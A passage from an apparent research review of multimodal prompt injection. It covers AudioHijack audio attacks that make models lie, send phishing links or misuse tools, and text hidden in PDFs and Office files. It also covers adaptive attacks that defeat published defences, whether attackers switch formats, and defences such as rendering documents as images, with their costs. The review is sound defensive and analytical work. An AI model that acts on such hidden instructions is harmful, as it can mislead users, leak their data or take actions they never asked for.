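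- refusing the user's request
- giving false information
- sending the user a phishing link
- adopting a different persona
- using tools without permission

The average success rate ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the behaviour. The first five behaviours concern what a model says, and the researchers tested them on all 13 models. They tested the sixth on the three models that could use tools, trying to make them search the web, download a file, or read a calendar and email its contents to someone else.

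Some results were below the averages. Attacks on SpeechGPT, an older model with a small vocabulary for representing sound, produced the intended misbehavior in only 15% to 42% of trials. Voxtral-Mini, from the French company Mistral AI, completed the calendar theft in only 59% of trials, partly because it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email. In a separate test on Google's Gemma-3n, the success rate fell from 97% to 58% as a recording with a 15-second altered passage grew from one minute to ten. Altering a longer passage reversed most of the drop.

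One of the hijacked models was a version of Ultravox. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) had found that Ultravox behaved almost exactly like a comparable cascade and relied on text-like internal representations. Even so, AudioHijack succeeded in 86% to 100% of its tool tests on Ultravox, so a direct system that normally behaves like a cascade can respond to sounds in which a listener hears no command.

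Chen and colleagues call the changes imperceptible, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the attack works. The altered recordings sound as if they were recorded in a room with a slight echo. The researchers used computed measures of sound quality rather than human listeners, and they compared each recording with a version that already had a natural echo, not with the original. A user might well notice the echo, though few people would take it for an attack.

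### Do closed models escape?

AudioHijack assumes that the attacker has the target model's weights, which is realistic for the many audio-language models that anyone can download. To test whether the attack also works through commercial services, Chen and colleagues prepared recordings using their own copies of Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini, then sent the recordings to three voice agents from Microsoft Azure and Mistral AI.

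| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft) | Voxtral-Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral-Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims not to hear | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Gives false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Sends a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Changes persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses tools | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The researchers sent only attacks that had already worked on their own copies, so these figures measure how often a successful attack also worked on the service. For Voxtral-Small, they used recordings prepared on Voxtral-Mini, which has the same audio encoder but a different language model. The lower rates suggest that the attack works less often when the target is only related to the model the attacker has.

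A closed model with no published relative would be even harder to attack this way. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their recordings transfer poorly between model families, and they report no successful attack on such a model. Keeping the weights private therefore helps against AudioHijack, unless the company has built its product on an open model or reused an open model's audio encoder. It doesn't prevent every audio attack, since Liu and colleagues succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o Audio without access to any weights.

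Chen and colleagues reported their findings to Microsoft and Mistral. In *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos*, Christian quotes Microsoft as thanking the researchers but saying that the study tested "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself". Microsoft added that it offers developers tools and guidance for building further protection into their applications. Mistral didn't respond to a request for comment from the magazine IEEE Spectrum.

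Microsoft's distinction is fair, because an application can require confirmation or deny the model access to sensitive tools. But it leaves much of the work to developers, and the statement announced no change to the model. Christian's scenario of a podcast taking over a nearby smart speaker goes further than the evidence, because Chen and colleagues tested models and simple voice agents, but no phones or smart speakers.

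### Trying to detect AudioHijack

Chen and colleagues tried several defences. The first, a prompt that explained the attack and gave examples, reduced the attacks' success rate by less than seven percentage points for most of the misbehaviours. They also asked the model to check whether its answer matched the user's request. This check caught only 28% of attacks and raised false alarms on 4% of harmless recordings. It almost never caught attacks that made the model refuse or claim it could not hear, since both look like ordinary failures.

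Another detection method hid part of the audio from the model and measured how much its predictions changed. With the threshold set so that the two error rates were equal, the method missed between 21% and 36% of attacks and wrongly flagged the same share of harmless recordings. The researchers also tried filtering or otherwise distorting the recording and checking whether the model's predictions changed, but this was little better than guessing.

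The most successful detector examined the model's attention, the weight it gave each part of its input while writing the answer. Altered recordings drew attention away from the user's request. The detector caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of the recordings it flagged were altered. The researchers then adapted the attack to disturb the model's attention less. The detector caught 69% of these adapted attacks, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than ten percentage points.

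A company that runs its own model could use this detector, but a customer with only API access usually can't see the model's attention. None of the defences replaced the recording with a transcript. Doing so would at least have shown whether the attack still works after conversion to text, although a system built to process recordings directly would lose much of its purpose if it always worked from transcripts.

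### Video

A video can include frames, a soundtrack and subtitles, and the application determines which of these the model receives. *WorldSense* (2025), a test of video understanding, gives models the frames alone, the frames with subtitles, or the frames with sound. An instruction in the soundtrack can't influence a model that receives only frames. Subtitles arrive as text, so a filter can check them, but an attacker could also use them to replace what the speakers say with different content.

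Most of the evidence concerns video frames. Hong and colleagues inserted a clip of white text on a black background into videos, again instructing Qwen2.5-Omni to produce a random string. The smaller model followed the instruction at least partly in 29.0% of cases and the larger one in 18.7%. A person watching the whole video could see the text, but someone who wants a summary may not watch it. One warning in the prompt raised the larger model's rate to 32.8%, and the other raised it to 39.2%. ERASE reduced both models' rates to zero, but it was again not tested against an adaptive attack.

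The false captions in Zhang and colleagues' surgical clips also appeared in the frames. None of these tests included an instruction in a video's soundtrack or subtitles. The audio studies make it plausible that a soundtrack could carry an attack to a model that receives the audio, but they don't show how often this would work when the model also processes the frames.

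## What happens when a system refuses or filters some formats?

To guard against prompt injection in files, a company can refuse a file type, remove suspicious parts of the files it accepts, or convert every file into another form, such as pictures of its pages. Refusal and removal leave some content for attackers to use, so their value depends partly on whether attackers switch to what still gets through.

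### Refusing a file type

A service that rejects PowerPoint files can't pass on an instruction in a slide's speaker notes. Refusing a file type blocks every attack that relies on it, including undiscovered ones, because the software only has to recognise the file type, not the attack. *Countermind* (2025), a proposed security design for language-model applications, also checks that a file's opening bytes match its extension, to catch renamed files.

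Refusing a file format also blocks the harmless files in that format. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 40% of American workers who use chatbots in their jobs had used them to summarise information from documents. Word, Excel and PowerPoint files are among the most common documents in business and government, so refusing them would make a chatbot much less useful at work.

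A service could accept only simple formats instead. Li points out that plain text and CSV files (tables stored as text) allow little difference between what the file stores and what a viewer displays, while Office files are among those that allow the most. Limiting uploads to plain text would prevent most of the content substitution described so far, but users would lose layout, charts and photographs. The limit also wouldn't stop instructions written in ordinary sentences. Those that Lian and colleagues put in Word documents would have reached the models just as easily from a text file.

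### Removing parts of an accepted file

A system can accept a file type but remove the parts where attackers tend to hide instructions. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) describes such a protocol for manuscripts. The software strips white text on a white background, text of size zero and several zero-width characters. It also clears the author and comment fields and deletes macros, which are small programs inside Office files. If a document's text layer doesn't match the visible page, the software flags it for a person to inspect rather than silently deleting it, because the mismatch may indicate tampering. Editors keep a log of everything removed.

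The log and the manual check are sensible because they let an innocent author contest a mistake. But even this cautious list can affect legitimate text, since two of the zero-width characters control how letters join in Persian and several Indian scripts, and one of them also holds many emojis together.

Deleting macros does little against prompt injection, because an injected instruction is only text. Companies often clean uploads with content disarm and reconstruction, which rebuilds a file without its embedded objects. Li argues that the misleading Office files in his study would get through this process, since they are valid and contain no malware.

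Li examined 2,229 public documents from a research archive and national open-data portals to find out how often ordinary files contain the features attackers use.

| Part of the file | Files that contain it | Legitimate use that removal could spoil |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker notes | 71% of presentations | Turning a slide deck into a script |
| Text outside the visible slide | 5% of presentations | Recovering earlier drafts |
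| Hidden text | 7% of Word files | Checking a document before publication |
| Hidden sheets | 6% of spreadsheets | Tracing the data behind a total |
| Cell comments | 5% of spreadsheets | Explaining unusual figures |

Anyone writing a rule to remove content from files has to guess what users will want. Someone who wants a summary of the slides won't miss the speaker notes, but someone who wants help rehearsing the talk will. Rejecting every file with a suspicious feature would be worse because it would block most presentations.

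Some filters flag text for its meaning rather than its location, and they make a different kind of mistake. DataFilter is a model that removes suspected injections from text before the main model reads it. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) lists a harmless recipe collection among the filter's false positives. The user had asked for a shopping list based on the recipes. Recipes consist largely of instructions, which may explain the error.

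Li's own defence, Prism, tries to avoid guessing by using the rules of the Office format to work out what Word or Excel would display, and gives the model only that. This removes hidden text and restores visible material that extraction software often misses, such as footers. On 28 additional test documents, three current models gave misleading answers every time with ordinary extraction and never with Prism. When Li used Prism only to check files, it flagged 5 of 193 harmless ones. However, Li generated the test documents without trying to defeat Prism, and in a separate test very small type got past the part of Prism that reads the file directly. A user who wanted a spreadsheet's hidden rows would also have to get them some other way.

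### The argument that attackers will switch

The case against refusing or filtering a format is that attackers will move to another one. This depends on three premises:

1. The system still accepts another route that can carry the attack.
2. The attacker knows about that route.
3. The route is about as useful to the attacker as the old one.

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on them. Suppose *N* attackers use a format, each with a chance *p* of success. The system then refuses it, and a share *d* of the attackers switch to another route, where their chance is *p*′. Refusal prevents

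*N*(*p* − *d* × *p*′)

successful attacks. If everyone switches and the new route is just as good, this is zero. But suppose 100 attackers each had a 10% chance, and half of them switch to a route with a 4% chance. The expected number of successes falls from ten to two. The numbers are invented, but they show that attackers can switch in large numbers without making the refusal pointless.

Some workflows accept only one format. A conference such as ICML sends its reviewers PDFs, so an author can't submit a recording instead. Matthew Elliott likewise lost his attack route when the Connecticut judge restricted him to paper filings. But accepting only PDFs limits attackers less than it seems to, because a single format can contain many routes, as the 25 kinds of PDF mismatch show.

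Attackers may also not know which formats still work, or that the one they relied on has been blocked. If a chatbot ignores speaker notes without saying so, a stranger who hides instructions in them and emails the presentation to a user gets no sign that the attack failed. An attacker who can open an account with the same chatbot can test their files first, as Trail of Bits did with its pictures.

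Many people who put instructions for AI systems on websites don't seem to adapt them when those systems change. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses in an October 2025 archive and added results from two services that scan internet-connected machines. They confirmed about 15,400 injected instructions, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. Where older copies of the archived pages existed, 66% had already contained an injection a year earlier. People who copy a standard line and leave it in place for a year are unlikely to notice when an AI company changes its software. Many of them only want to keep AI systems away from their content.

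The remaining route may also be much less useful to an attacker. AudioHijack requires a copy of the target model or a closely related one, and an image that reveals text when shrunk has to suit the product that shrinks it. Agents in Zhao and colleagues' tests seldom acted on the hidden instructions they read. But the other route sometimes works better, as the Ghostcommit researchers found when they moved a request from text to an image. Refusing one format could do harm if it led attackers to a better route they had overlooked.

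### What partial filters let through

Liu and Ming's split-view study gives some evidence on whether other routes remain. After the main tests, they sent the same misleading PDFs to other model versions and through other companies' cloud platforms.

| Comparison | Mismatches exposed, out of 25 | What no longer got through |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, through OpenAI | 21 and 18 | Text off the page or shrunk almost to nothing |
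| GPT-5.4, through OpenAI and through Microsoft's Azure | 21 and 17 | The same, plus one reading-order mismatch |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, through Anthropic and through Amazon's Bedrock | 15 and 15 | Nothing |

Liu and Ming attribute the improvements to changes in the software that prepares the PDF. This seems likely, because the same three kinds of hidden text disappeared when OpenAI released a new model and when Microsoft hosted the old one. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which differ a good deal in ability, were all exposed to the same 15 mismatches.

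OpenDataLoader was the only extraction program in the study that advertised built-in filters against prompt injection in PDFs. It blocked three of the eleven kinds of hidden text but let through the other eight, along with one false declaration and two reading-order mismatches, for a total of 11. LlamaParse, which advertised none, let through 10, so a company can't judge a program's safety by whether it advertises filters.

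Kimi K2.6 removed most of the separate hidden paragraphs that Liu and Ming tried to get into its summaries. But the same hiding methods often worked when they added only a few hidden characters to a visible code, and Kimi gave the longer code as its answer. Liu and Ming infer that Kimi filters whole blocks of text. Such a small addition could matter more than a paragraph, because a reader may notice an odd claim in a summary but miss a wrong character in a reference number.

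Li found a similar pattern in Office files in October 2026. ChatGPT resisted all 30 attempts that relied on hidden text or on material missing from the extracted text. But all 20 attempts that relied on visible content succeeded. ChatGPT either repeated a spreadsheet total a thousand times larger than the one on the screen or reversed who owed what to whom in a contract clause on a slide. The spreadsheet also misled Claude, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot every time. Li couldn't see how ChatGPT processed the files, so its resistance may have come from a filter, the extraction software or the model.

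Liu and Ming used the same documents throughout and never revised one after a filter blocked it, and Li's attacks were also fixed in advance, so these results don't show attackers adapting. They support only the first premise, that another route usually remains, and they concern content substitution, not commands.

### The Attacker Moves Second

Studies of attackers who adapt to defences have mainly let them change their wording. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, thought these rates were unrealistically low because the original tests had used fixed or weak attacks.

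The researchers tried an attack, revised it based on the result and tried again. One method calculated which changes to the text would push the model towards the response the attacker wanted. Another trained a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for success, and a third had a model rewrite the most promising attempts. The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work.

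Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Two of them, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, remind the model what the user wants, the first by adding markings and the second by repeating the request. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive attacks 96%. These three tests used AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which an agent uses tools, so an attack succeeded if the agent did something for the attacker.

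Guardrail classifiers did little better. The attack got past three of them, including Google's Model Armor, more than 90% of the time, and past a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office messages, so a classifier could hardly block them without also blocking real messages. The human participants together solved every problem in a selected set, while the automated search solved 69%.

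The attackers had considerable advantages. In the classifier tests, the automated attack received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt, which a stranger sending an email would not normally see. The researchers also set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. Two of the 12 defences were aimed mainly at jailbreaks. The tests also differed too much for the percentages to be used to rank the defences.

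All of the attacks were text, so the study doesn't show what happens when a system withdraws a format. It suggests that an attacker may not need another format, because rewording the instruction may be enough if the system still accepts any text from strangers. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers worth having because they stop unsophisticated attacks, and most of the instructions found on the open web are unsophisticated.

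### Adaptive attacks since 2025

Later studies have mostly confirmed that fixed tests make defences look too strong, although the size of the difference varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on two small open models. The highest success rate, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones on Qwen3-4B, and by 11.5 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These increases are much smaller than those Nasr and colleagues found, probably partly because the attackers' methods and resources differed.

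*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements of defences with more than 20,000 attacks meant to make a target model reveal a secret. Another language model kept revising the attacks over hundreds of rounds. Every arrangement that relied on the target model to protect itself eventually failed. The defence that held was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user received it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This is a strong result, but for a narrow task, because a program can't recognise a false summary as easily as it can search an answer for a known password.

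Some developers have become more careful about their claims. *RAISED* (2026), which describes a training method for protecting agents, claims only that the method resists fixed attacks. Its developers also tried an adaptive attack, but the attacking software never received a useful signal to learn from, so they rightly did not count its failure as evidence of robustness.

The most recent test suggests that models themselves have improved a great deal. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (November 2026) had 16 cooperating AI agents attack models from Google and other companies. Each of the 100 scenarios gave the target model a task and some tools, and put the attacker's text in one tool's output. The attack succeeded if the model then used an unrelated tool exactly as the attacker wanted. The requested actions were often harmless,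 so that a model couldn't pass the test just by recognising a dangerous request.

With up to 320 attempts per scenario, the strongest attacker failed in 66% of scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon, 10% against Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 1% each against Gemini 3.6 Flash and the open models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Three weaker Gemini models used as attackers never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon within the first 150 attempts, while another copy of Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 13% of scenarios.

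Google's researchers had switched off the defences that normally surround the Gemini models, so these figures are for the models alone. In a smaller test with the defences on, their attack succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, using up to 25 attempts. The attacker also learned the result of each attempt, an advantage available to someone who can practise on the same product but not to someone who sends a single email to a stranger's assistant.

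### Have attackers switched formats?

No published study appears to have tested how an attacker with a fixed goal responds as formats are withdrawn one at a time. In the closest experiment, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the instructions they had found on websites and gave the pages containing them to 13 models in four forms. They asked for a summary each time and checked whether the model followed the instruction instead.

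| Form of the web page | Instruction followed | Model produced an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Page source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The models followed the instructions most often in plain text. Khodayari and colleagues explain that the other forms preserve signs that a passage was hidden, such as its styling, whereas plain text makes it look like part of the article. A filter that removes the formatting but keeps the hidden words may therefore increase the risk. The comparison with the source code and the full response is less clear, because those inputs were often too long for the smaller models and caused errors. The researchers did not withdraw a format or revise instructions that had failed.

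Reports of real attacks don't show attackers switching formats either. The websites that sought cryptocurrency payments in Mascellino's July report used web text, and the phishing campaign in Mascellino's October report used email. Neither report describes attackers who had abandoned another format. The makers of the fake advertisement that Unit 42 found used many hiding places at once instead of waiting for a filter to block one.

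Criminals have switched file formats to deliver malware. Microsoft announced in October 2021 and February 2022 that Office would block certain macros by default, because criminals often used them to infect computers. *Attacks using Office macros decline in wake of Microsoft action* (Mello, 2022) reports that the security company Proofpoint saw use of attachments with macros fall by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same period, use of attachments in three other file types rose by nearly 175%, according to *Threat actors use new attack techniques after Microsoft blocked macros by default* (Paganini, 2022). These were ISO and RAR files, which contain other files, and Windows shortcuts.

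A second change followed within months. Windows labels downloaded files, but files inside an ISO escaped the label until Microsoft fixed this in November 2022. CrowdStrike's *QakBot eCrime Campaign Leverages Microsoft OneNote Attachments* reports that ISO use then began to decline as attackers adapted again. Proofpoint also observed that when one group adopted a new technique, others often copied it within weeks or months.

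The malware figures count attachments sent, not computers infected, so blocking macros may still have prevented infections. The two percentages also have different starting points, so they can't be used to work out how many attackers switched. Malware was already profitable and had many established methods, whereas prompt injection has few documented victims so far. If injected files become profitable, attackers will have more reason to look for another format when one is refused, and refusing a format will probably protect users less than it does now.

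## Does turning documents into images stop the attack?

A chatbot can convert every document into images and give the model only the images. Researchers claim that this keeps text that isn't visible on the page from reaching the model. They also claim that models are less likely to obey an instruction in an image than the same instruction in text, a difference they call the modality gap.

The two benefits cover different attacks. Dropping hidden text stops both hidden commands and hidden false claims. The modality gap also weakens visible commands, which made up more than a third of those Unit 42 found on websites. It probably does little against false claims, because a model can repeat a wrong price without following an instruction. For instance, the false captions in the surgical videos misled models even though they were part of the image.

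The protection a user gets depends on how the software makes the picture. If it draws the page as a PDF viewer would, white text on a white background disappears. If it extracts the text and draws it on a blank page, the hidden words become visible, and only the modality gap protects the user. The attacker's words were legible in the images used in the two main studies of the modality gap, so those studies measured only the protection from that gap.

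### Hidden text and long PDFs

The best evidence for the first benefit comes from Liu and Ming (2026), who tested 25 misleading one-page PDFs on Gemini 3's chat website. None made the model repeat false text. They then put harmless pages in front of each misleading page. Still none of the PDFs worked at 40 or 80 total pages, but 21 worked at 120 pages, including all eleven kinds of hidden text and all three false declarations.

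The website gave the user no sign that it had changed how it read the file. Liu and Ming suggest that it switches to text extraction for long documents to save money, since the cost of processing images rises with the number of pages. They inferred this without seeing Google's software, but it is hard to think of another explanation for so large a jump. They didn't establish where between 80 and 120 pages the switch happens, and Google may have changed the threshold since. An attacker who writes the document can easily make it long enough to pass the threshold.

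Similarly, Claude analyses both the text and the visual elements of PDFs of up to 100 pages, but only the text of longer ones, according to Anthropic's help page *Upload files to Claude*.

Even a short PDF may reach the model as both images and text. Anthropic's developer guide *PDF support* explains that the company's API turns each page into an image and supplies the extracted text with it. OpenAI's *File inputs* describes the same combination, and changing the level of image detail doesn't remove the text. According to Google's *Document understanding*, Gemini 3 models also receive both the page images and the text embedded in the PDF.

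Companies have a good reason to send both extracted text and page images, since the text preserves names and numbers that a model might misread in an image. But hidden text still reaches the model through the extracted text, and the image helps only if the model detects that the two disagree. In Liu and Ming's API tests, models from all three companies often repeated the hidden version. For formats other than PDF, such as Word files, the three companies' guides describe only text extraction. A developer who wants to keep hidden text from the model therefore has to convert the pages to images and send only the images.

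### Measuring the modality gap

Suppose that the system policy, the user's question, the document and the injected instruction all stay the same, and only the form of the document changes. Let *T* be the attack success rate when the document arrives as text, and *I* the rate when it arrives as an image. The modality gap is

*G* = *T* − *I*

A positive gap means that the picture weakened the attack.

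Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, first looked for the gap with harmless instructions. They gave six models pairs of requests that no single answer could satisfy, such as to write a sentence about a cat and to write one about a dog. One request arrived as text and the other in a picture. When the models received only one of the two, they nearly always followed it, so they could read and carry out instructions in pictures. When they received both, they usually followed the text. Claude Haiku 4.5 was about twice as likely to follow the text as the picture, and Kimi-K2.6 about 300 times as likely. (The second figure sounds more precise than it is. Each model had 420 trials, so Kimi can have chosen the picture only about once.)

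Zhang and colleagues think this preference comes from training. In a stage called instruction tuning, developers teach a model to follow instructions, mostly with written examples. Pictures in its training usually appear as things to describe or answer questions about. The model therefore learns to act on written requests and to treat pictures as material to analyze.

### Pictionary against fixed attacks

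Zhang and colleagues used the gap to build a defence called Pictionary, published in September 2026. Pictionary keeps the system policy and the user's question as text, but converts everything untrusted into images, including uploaded documents and whatever the model's tools return. It doesn't try to work out which parts are dangerous, and it doesn't remove or rewrite any words.

The researchers tested ten models on two benchmarks, in both of which the attacker wanted the model to take an action. In DirectInject, the user asked for a summary of a document and answers to three questions about it, while an instruction in the document told the model to use an unrelated tool, for example to transfer money or delete a file. The attack succeeded if the model called that tool, even with the wrong details. (Despite the benchmark's name, this is indirect injection whenever a third party wrote the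 document.) In AgentDojo, the instruction appeared in a tool's output during a longer task, and the attack succeeded only if the agent carried it out exactly.

Rendering documents as images never increased the success rate of seven fixed attacks, and often reduced it greatly. On DirectInject, the rate fell to zero for four of the five models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including GPT-5.4 mini, which had started at 75.0%. The fifth, GPT-5.5, was already at zero with text. Kimi-K2.6 fell from 80.4% to 7.1%. The rates for the two Gemini 3.1 models, Qwen3.6-plus and Grok 4.3 also fell, but remained between 46% and 64%. On AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 mini fell from 29.2% to 7.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 83.1% to 41.5%.

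Pictionary also did better than three earlier defences in a smaller comparison on DirectInject. Against three attacks found by an automated search, it held the success rate to 3.6% on each of three models. DataFilter, the model that removes suspected injections from text, allowed success rates between 12.5% and 32.1% and spoiled more of the users' answers. Nobody adapted the attacks to each defence, so the comparison shows only how well the four defences stopped the same three attacks.

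### Pictionary against adaptive attacks

Fixed attacks make defences look too strong, so Zhang and colleagues tested Pictionary much harder than most developers test their own defences. Two automated attackers searched for better attacks, separately for text and for pictures. Seven experienced human testers also spent 144 hours attacking four of the models, at a cost of about $20,000. They could see each model's answers and the tools it called. Of the 2,894 attacks they submitted, 386 worked on at least one model.

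The researchers then pooled the attacks from all three sources and tested them all on six models, using AgentDojo's banking tasks. Each task was paired with a goal for the attacker, and the pair counted as compromised if any attack in the pool worked.

| Model (2026) | Pairs compromised, text | Pairs compromised, image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
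| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

These figures are worst cases over a large pool of attacks, so a single attack would succeed far less often. The defence made a very large difference for Claude Haiku 4.5 but almost none for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. It also did little for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which already resisted most attacks in text. The paper reports 45 pairs for every model, but the percentages for the Claude and GPT models fit a total of 42, not 45. With 42 pairs, rendering prevented one of eight compromises for GPT-5.5 and one of six for Claude Opus 4.7, which could easily be chance.

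The 97.6% result for Claude Haiku 4.5 was also measured on an unusually compliant version of the model, because Zhang and colleagues had given it a standing instruction to act without asking for clarification. Without that instruction, none of the attacks in their reported trials worked, often because the model put off making a payment when the details were unclear.

Attackers did much better when they developed their attacks on images. On DirectInject, one of the automated methods compromised Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in 14.3% of trials when the researchers rendered its text attacks as images, and in 56.1% when it developed the attacks on images from the start. Even against attacks adapted in this way, turning documents into images still substantially protects Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi-K2.6. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked in 2025 failed more than 90% of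 the time, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

### What the defence costs

Turning documents into images mostly didn't make the chatbots less useful, as a defence that made documents hard to read would. Without an attack, every model answered all the DirectInject questions correctly from images. On τ²-Bench, a set of long customer-service conversations, three models' task completion rates fell by 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points.

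Programming was harder. On 100 software repairs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, Kimi-K2.6 solved 65% with or without Pictionary, but GPT-5.4 mini fell from 66% to 56% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 66% to 57%. To change a line of code, these agents had to reproduce the existing line exactly, so a single missing underscore made the edit fail. With Pictionary, 37.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's edits failed because the program couldn't find the line, up from 0.8%. The final results suffered much less because the agent could try again.

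Mistakes with numbers are more worrying than failed edits, because a failed edit is obvious. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to copy out pages from AgentDojo, every model got at least 97% of the words right. But Claude Haiku 4.5 made an error in about 7% of the items that contained digits, email addresses or web links, and many of the models' errors involved long account numbers. If an assistant pays an invoice it has read as an image, the user may not notice that the assistant dropped a zero from the account number.

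Such errors could also make the defence look better than it is, because an attack counts as failed if the agent follows it but sends the money to a misread account. Zhang and colleagues checked this by counting attempts as successes even when the details were wrong. With fixed attacks, this raised the success rate on images by at most 6.2 percentage points, so misreading explains only a small part of the protection.

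Images also cost more to process than text. In the six combinations of model and benchmark where the researchers measured cost, the total rose by 26% to 55%. A bank would probably pay that for an assistant that handles money, but the extra cost gives the provider of a free chatbot a reason to handle long documents the way Google's website seems to.

### The same defence with speech

If the protection comes from moving untrusted words out of the text channel, speech should work as well as images. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having software read the DirectInject documents aloud to two audio-language models, while the trusted instructions stayed in text. On GPT-Audio Mini, 27.3% of the attacks succeeded as text but only 1.3% as speech. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus was more vulnerable, at 50.5% for text and 15.8% for speech. Under attack, switching from text to speech lowered GPT-Audio Mini's accuracy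 on the user's questions from 100% to 91.3% but raised Qwen's from 82.1% to 93.4%.

This is compatible with *Piggybacking on Perception*, in which Gemini 3 Pro usually followed an outsider's spoken instructions, because the user in that study was speaking too, so the model had no written request to rank above the attacker's voice. Zhang and colleagues offer the speech version only as a proof of concept, because generating speech takes time and money, and long documents would make very long recordings.

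### Will the gap last?

In one test of their explanation for the gap between text and image attacks, Zhang and colleagues compared four open models before and after instruction tuning. With tuning, the success rate of text attacks on Qwen3.5-9B rose from 2.4% to 69.0%, while that of image attacks rose only from zero to 4.8%. The other three models also became more vulnerable to text than to images. However, InternVL3.5-38B already had a large gap before tuning, with success rates of 50.0% for text and 2.4% for images. Instruction tuning therefore seems to widen the gap, but it can't be the only cause.

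In the second, more informative test, Zhang and colleagues drew about 12,400 harmless written instructions as pictures and trained three open models to follow them. Although the training examples contained no attacks, the success rate of image attacks rose by 13 to 19 percentage points on every model. The researchers didn't train comparison models on the same instructions as text, so part of the increase may come from the models becoming more likely to follow instructions in general.

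Developers have good reason to teach models to take instructions from images, since people photograph worksheets and forms and expect a chatbot to follow them. They also train agents to operate computers from screenshots. This training could unintentionally weaken Pictionary's protection, so a company that relied on it would have to test it again with every new model.

### Three commands on six models

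An average success rate can hide large differences between commands. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, tested three commands separately in November. They gave six models 191 documents with questions about them, once as text and once as page images. The attacker in this study wanted to change what the model said. One command told the model to add a line after its answer, another to put the answer in a particular format, and the third to replace the answer with a fixed phrase.

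| Model (2026) | Added a line, text → image | Changed the format, text → image | Replaced the answer, text → image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8% → 5.0% | 71.7% → 11.4% | 98.7% → 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0% → 47.3% | 97.9% → 59.8% | 30.6% → 0.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0% → 0.0% | 72.1% → 0.0% | 29.5% → 1.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.9% → 0.6% | 89.3% → 6.7% | 3.6% → 0.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.1% → 4.5% | 61.6% → 1.9% | 0.2% → 0.0% |
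| Haiku 5.5 | 2.5% → 0.0% | 5.1% → 0.0% | 0.9% → 0.0% |

Rendering helped in every case, but Qwen still replaced its answer in 77.96% of the image trials. Anyone who had tested Qwen with only the first two commands would have concluded that rendering nearly solved the problem. Gemini was the most vulnerable model to the first two commands in images but almost immune to the third, so the ranking also depends on the command. Liu and colleagues don't explain why Qwen replaced its answer so much more often than the other models. A user would at least notice a fixed phrase in place of the answer, but could mistake an extra line at the end for part of it.

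In the same study, the size of the gap also depended on how the software drew the page and how the attacker worded and placed the command. Pages that were harder to read gave more protection but led to worse answers.

Turning documents into images hardly changed the quality of answers to the documents' original questions. Liu and colleagues scored each answer by how much its wording overlapped with a reference answer, and image scores were 93% to 102% of text scores. They then wrote new questions that required the model to combine two passages. On these, Qwen's image score fell to 62% of its text score and GPT-5-nano's to 89%, while the other four models lost little or nothing. A company that tests rendering only with simple questions could miss this drop.

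### Several attempts

In a further experiment on 60 documents, Liu and colleagues gave the attacker up to eight attempts per document and counted a success if any of them worked. For the command to add a line, Qwen's modality gap shrank from 37 percentage points with one attempt to 3 with eight. For the format command, the gap disappeared because the attack succeeded on every document in both forms. Gemini's gap closed in much the same way for these two commands, but not for the replacement command. GPT-5-nano kept a clear gap for all three commands, regardless of the number of attempts.

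Part of this is arithmetic. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is

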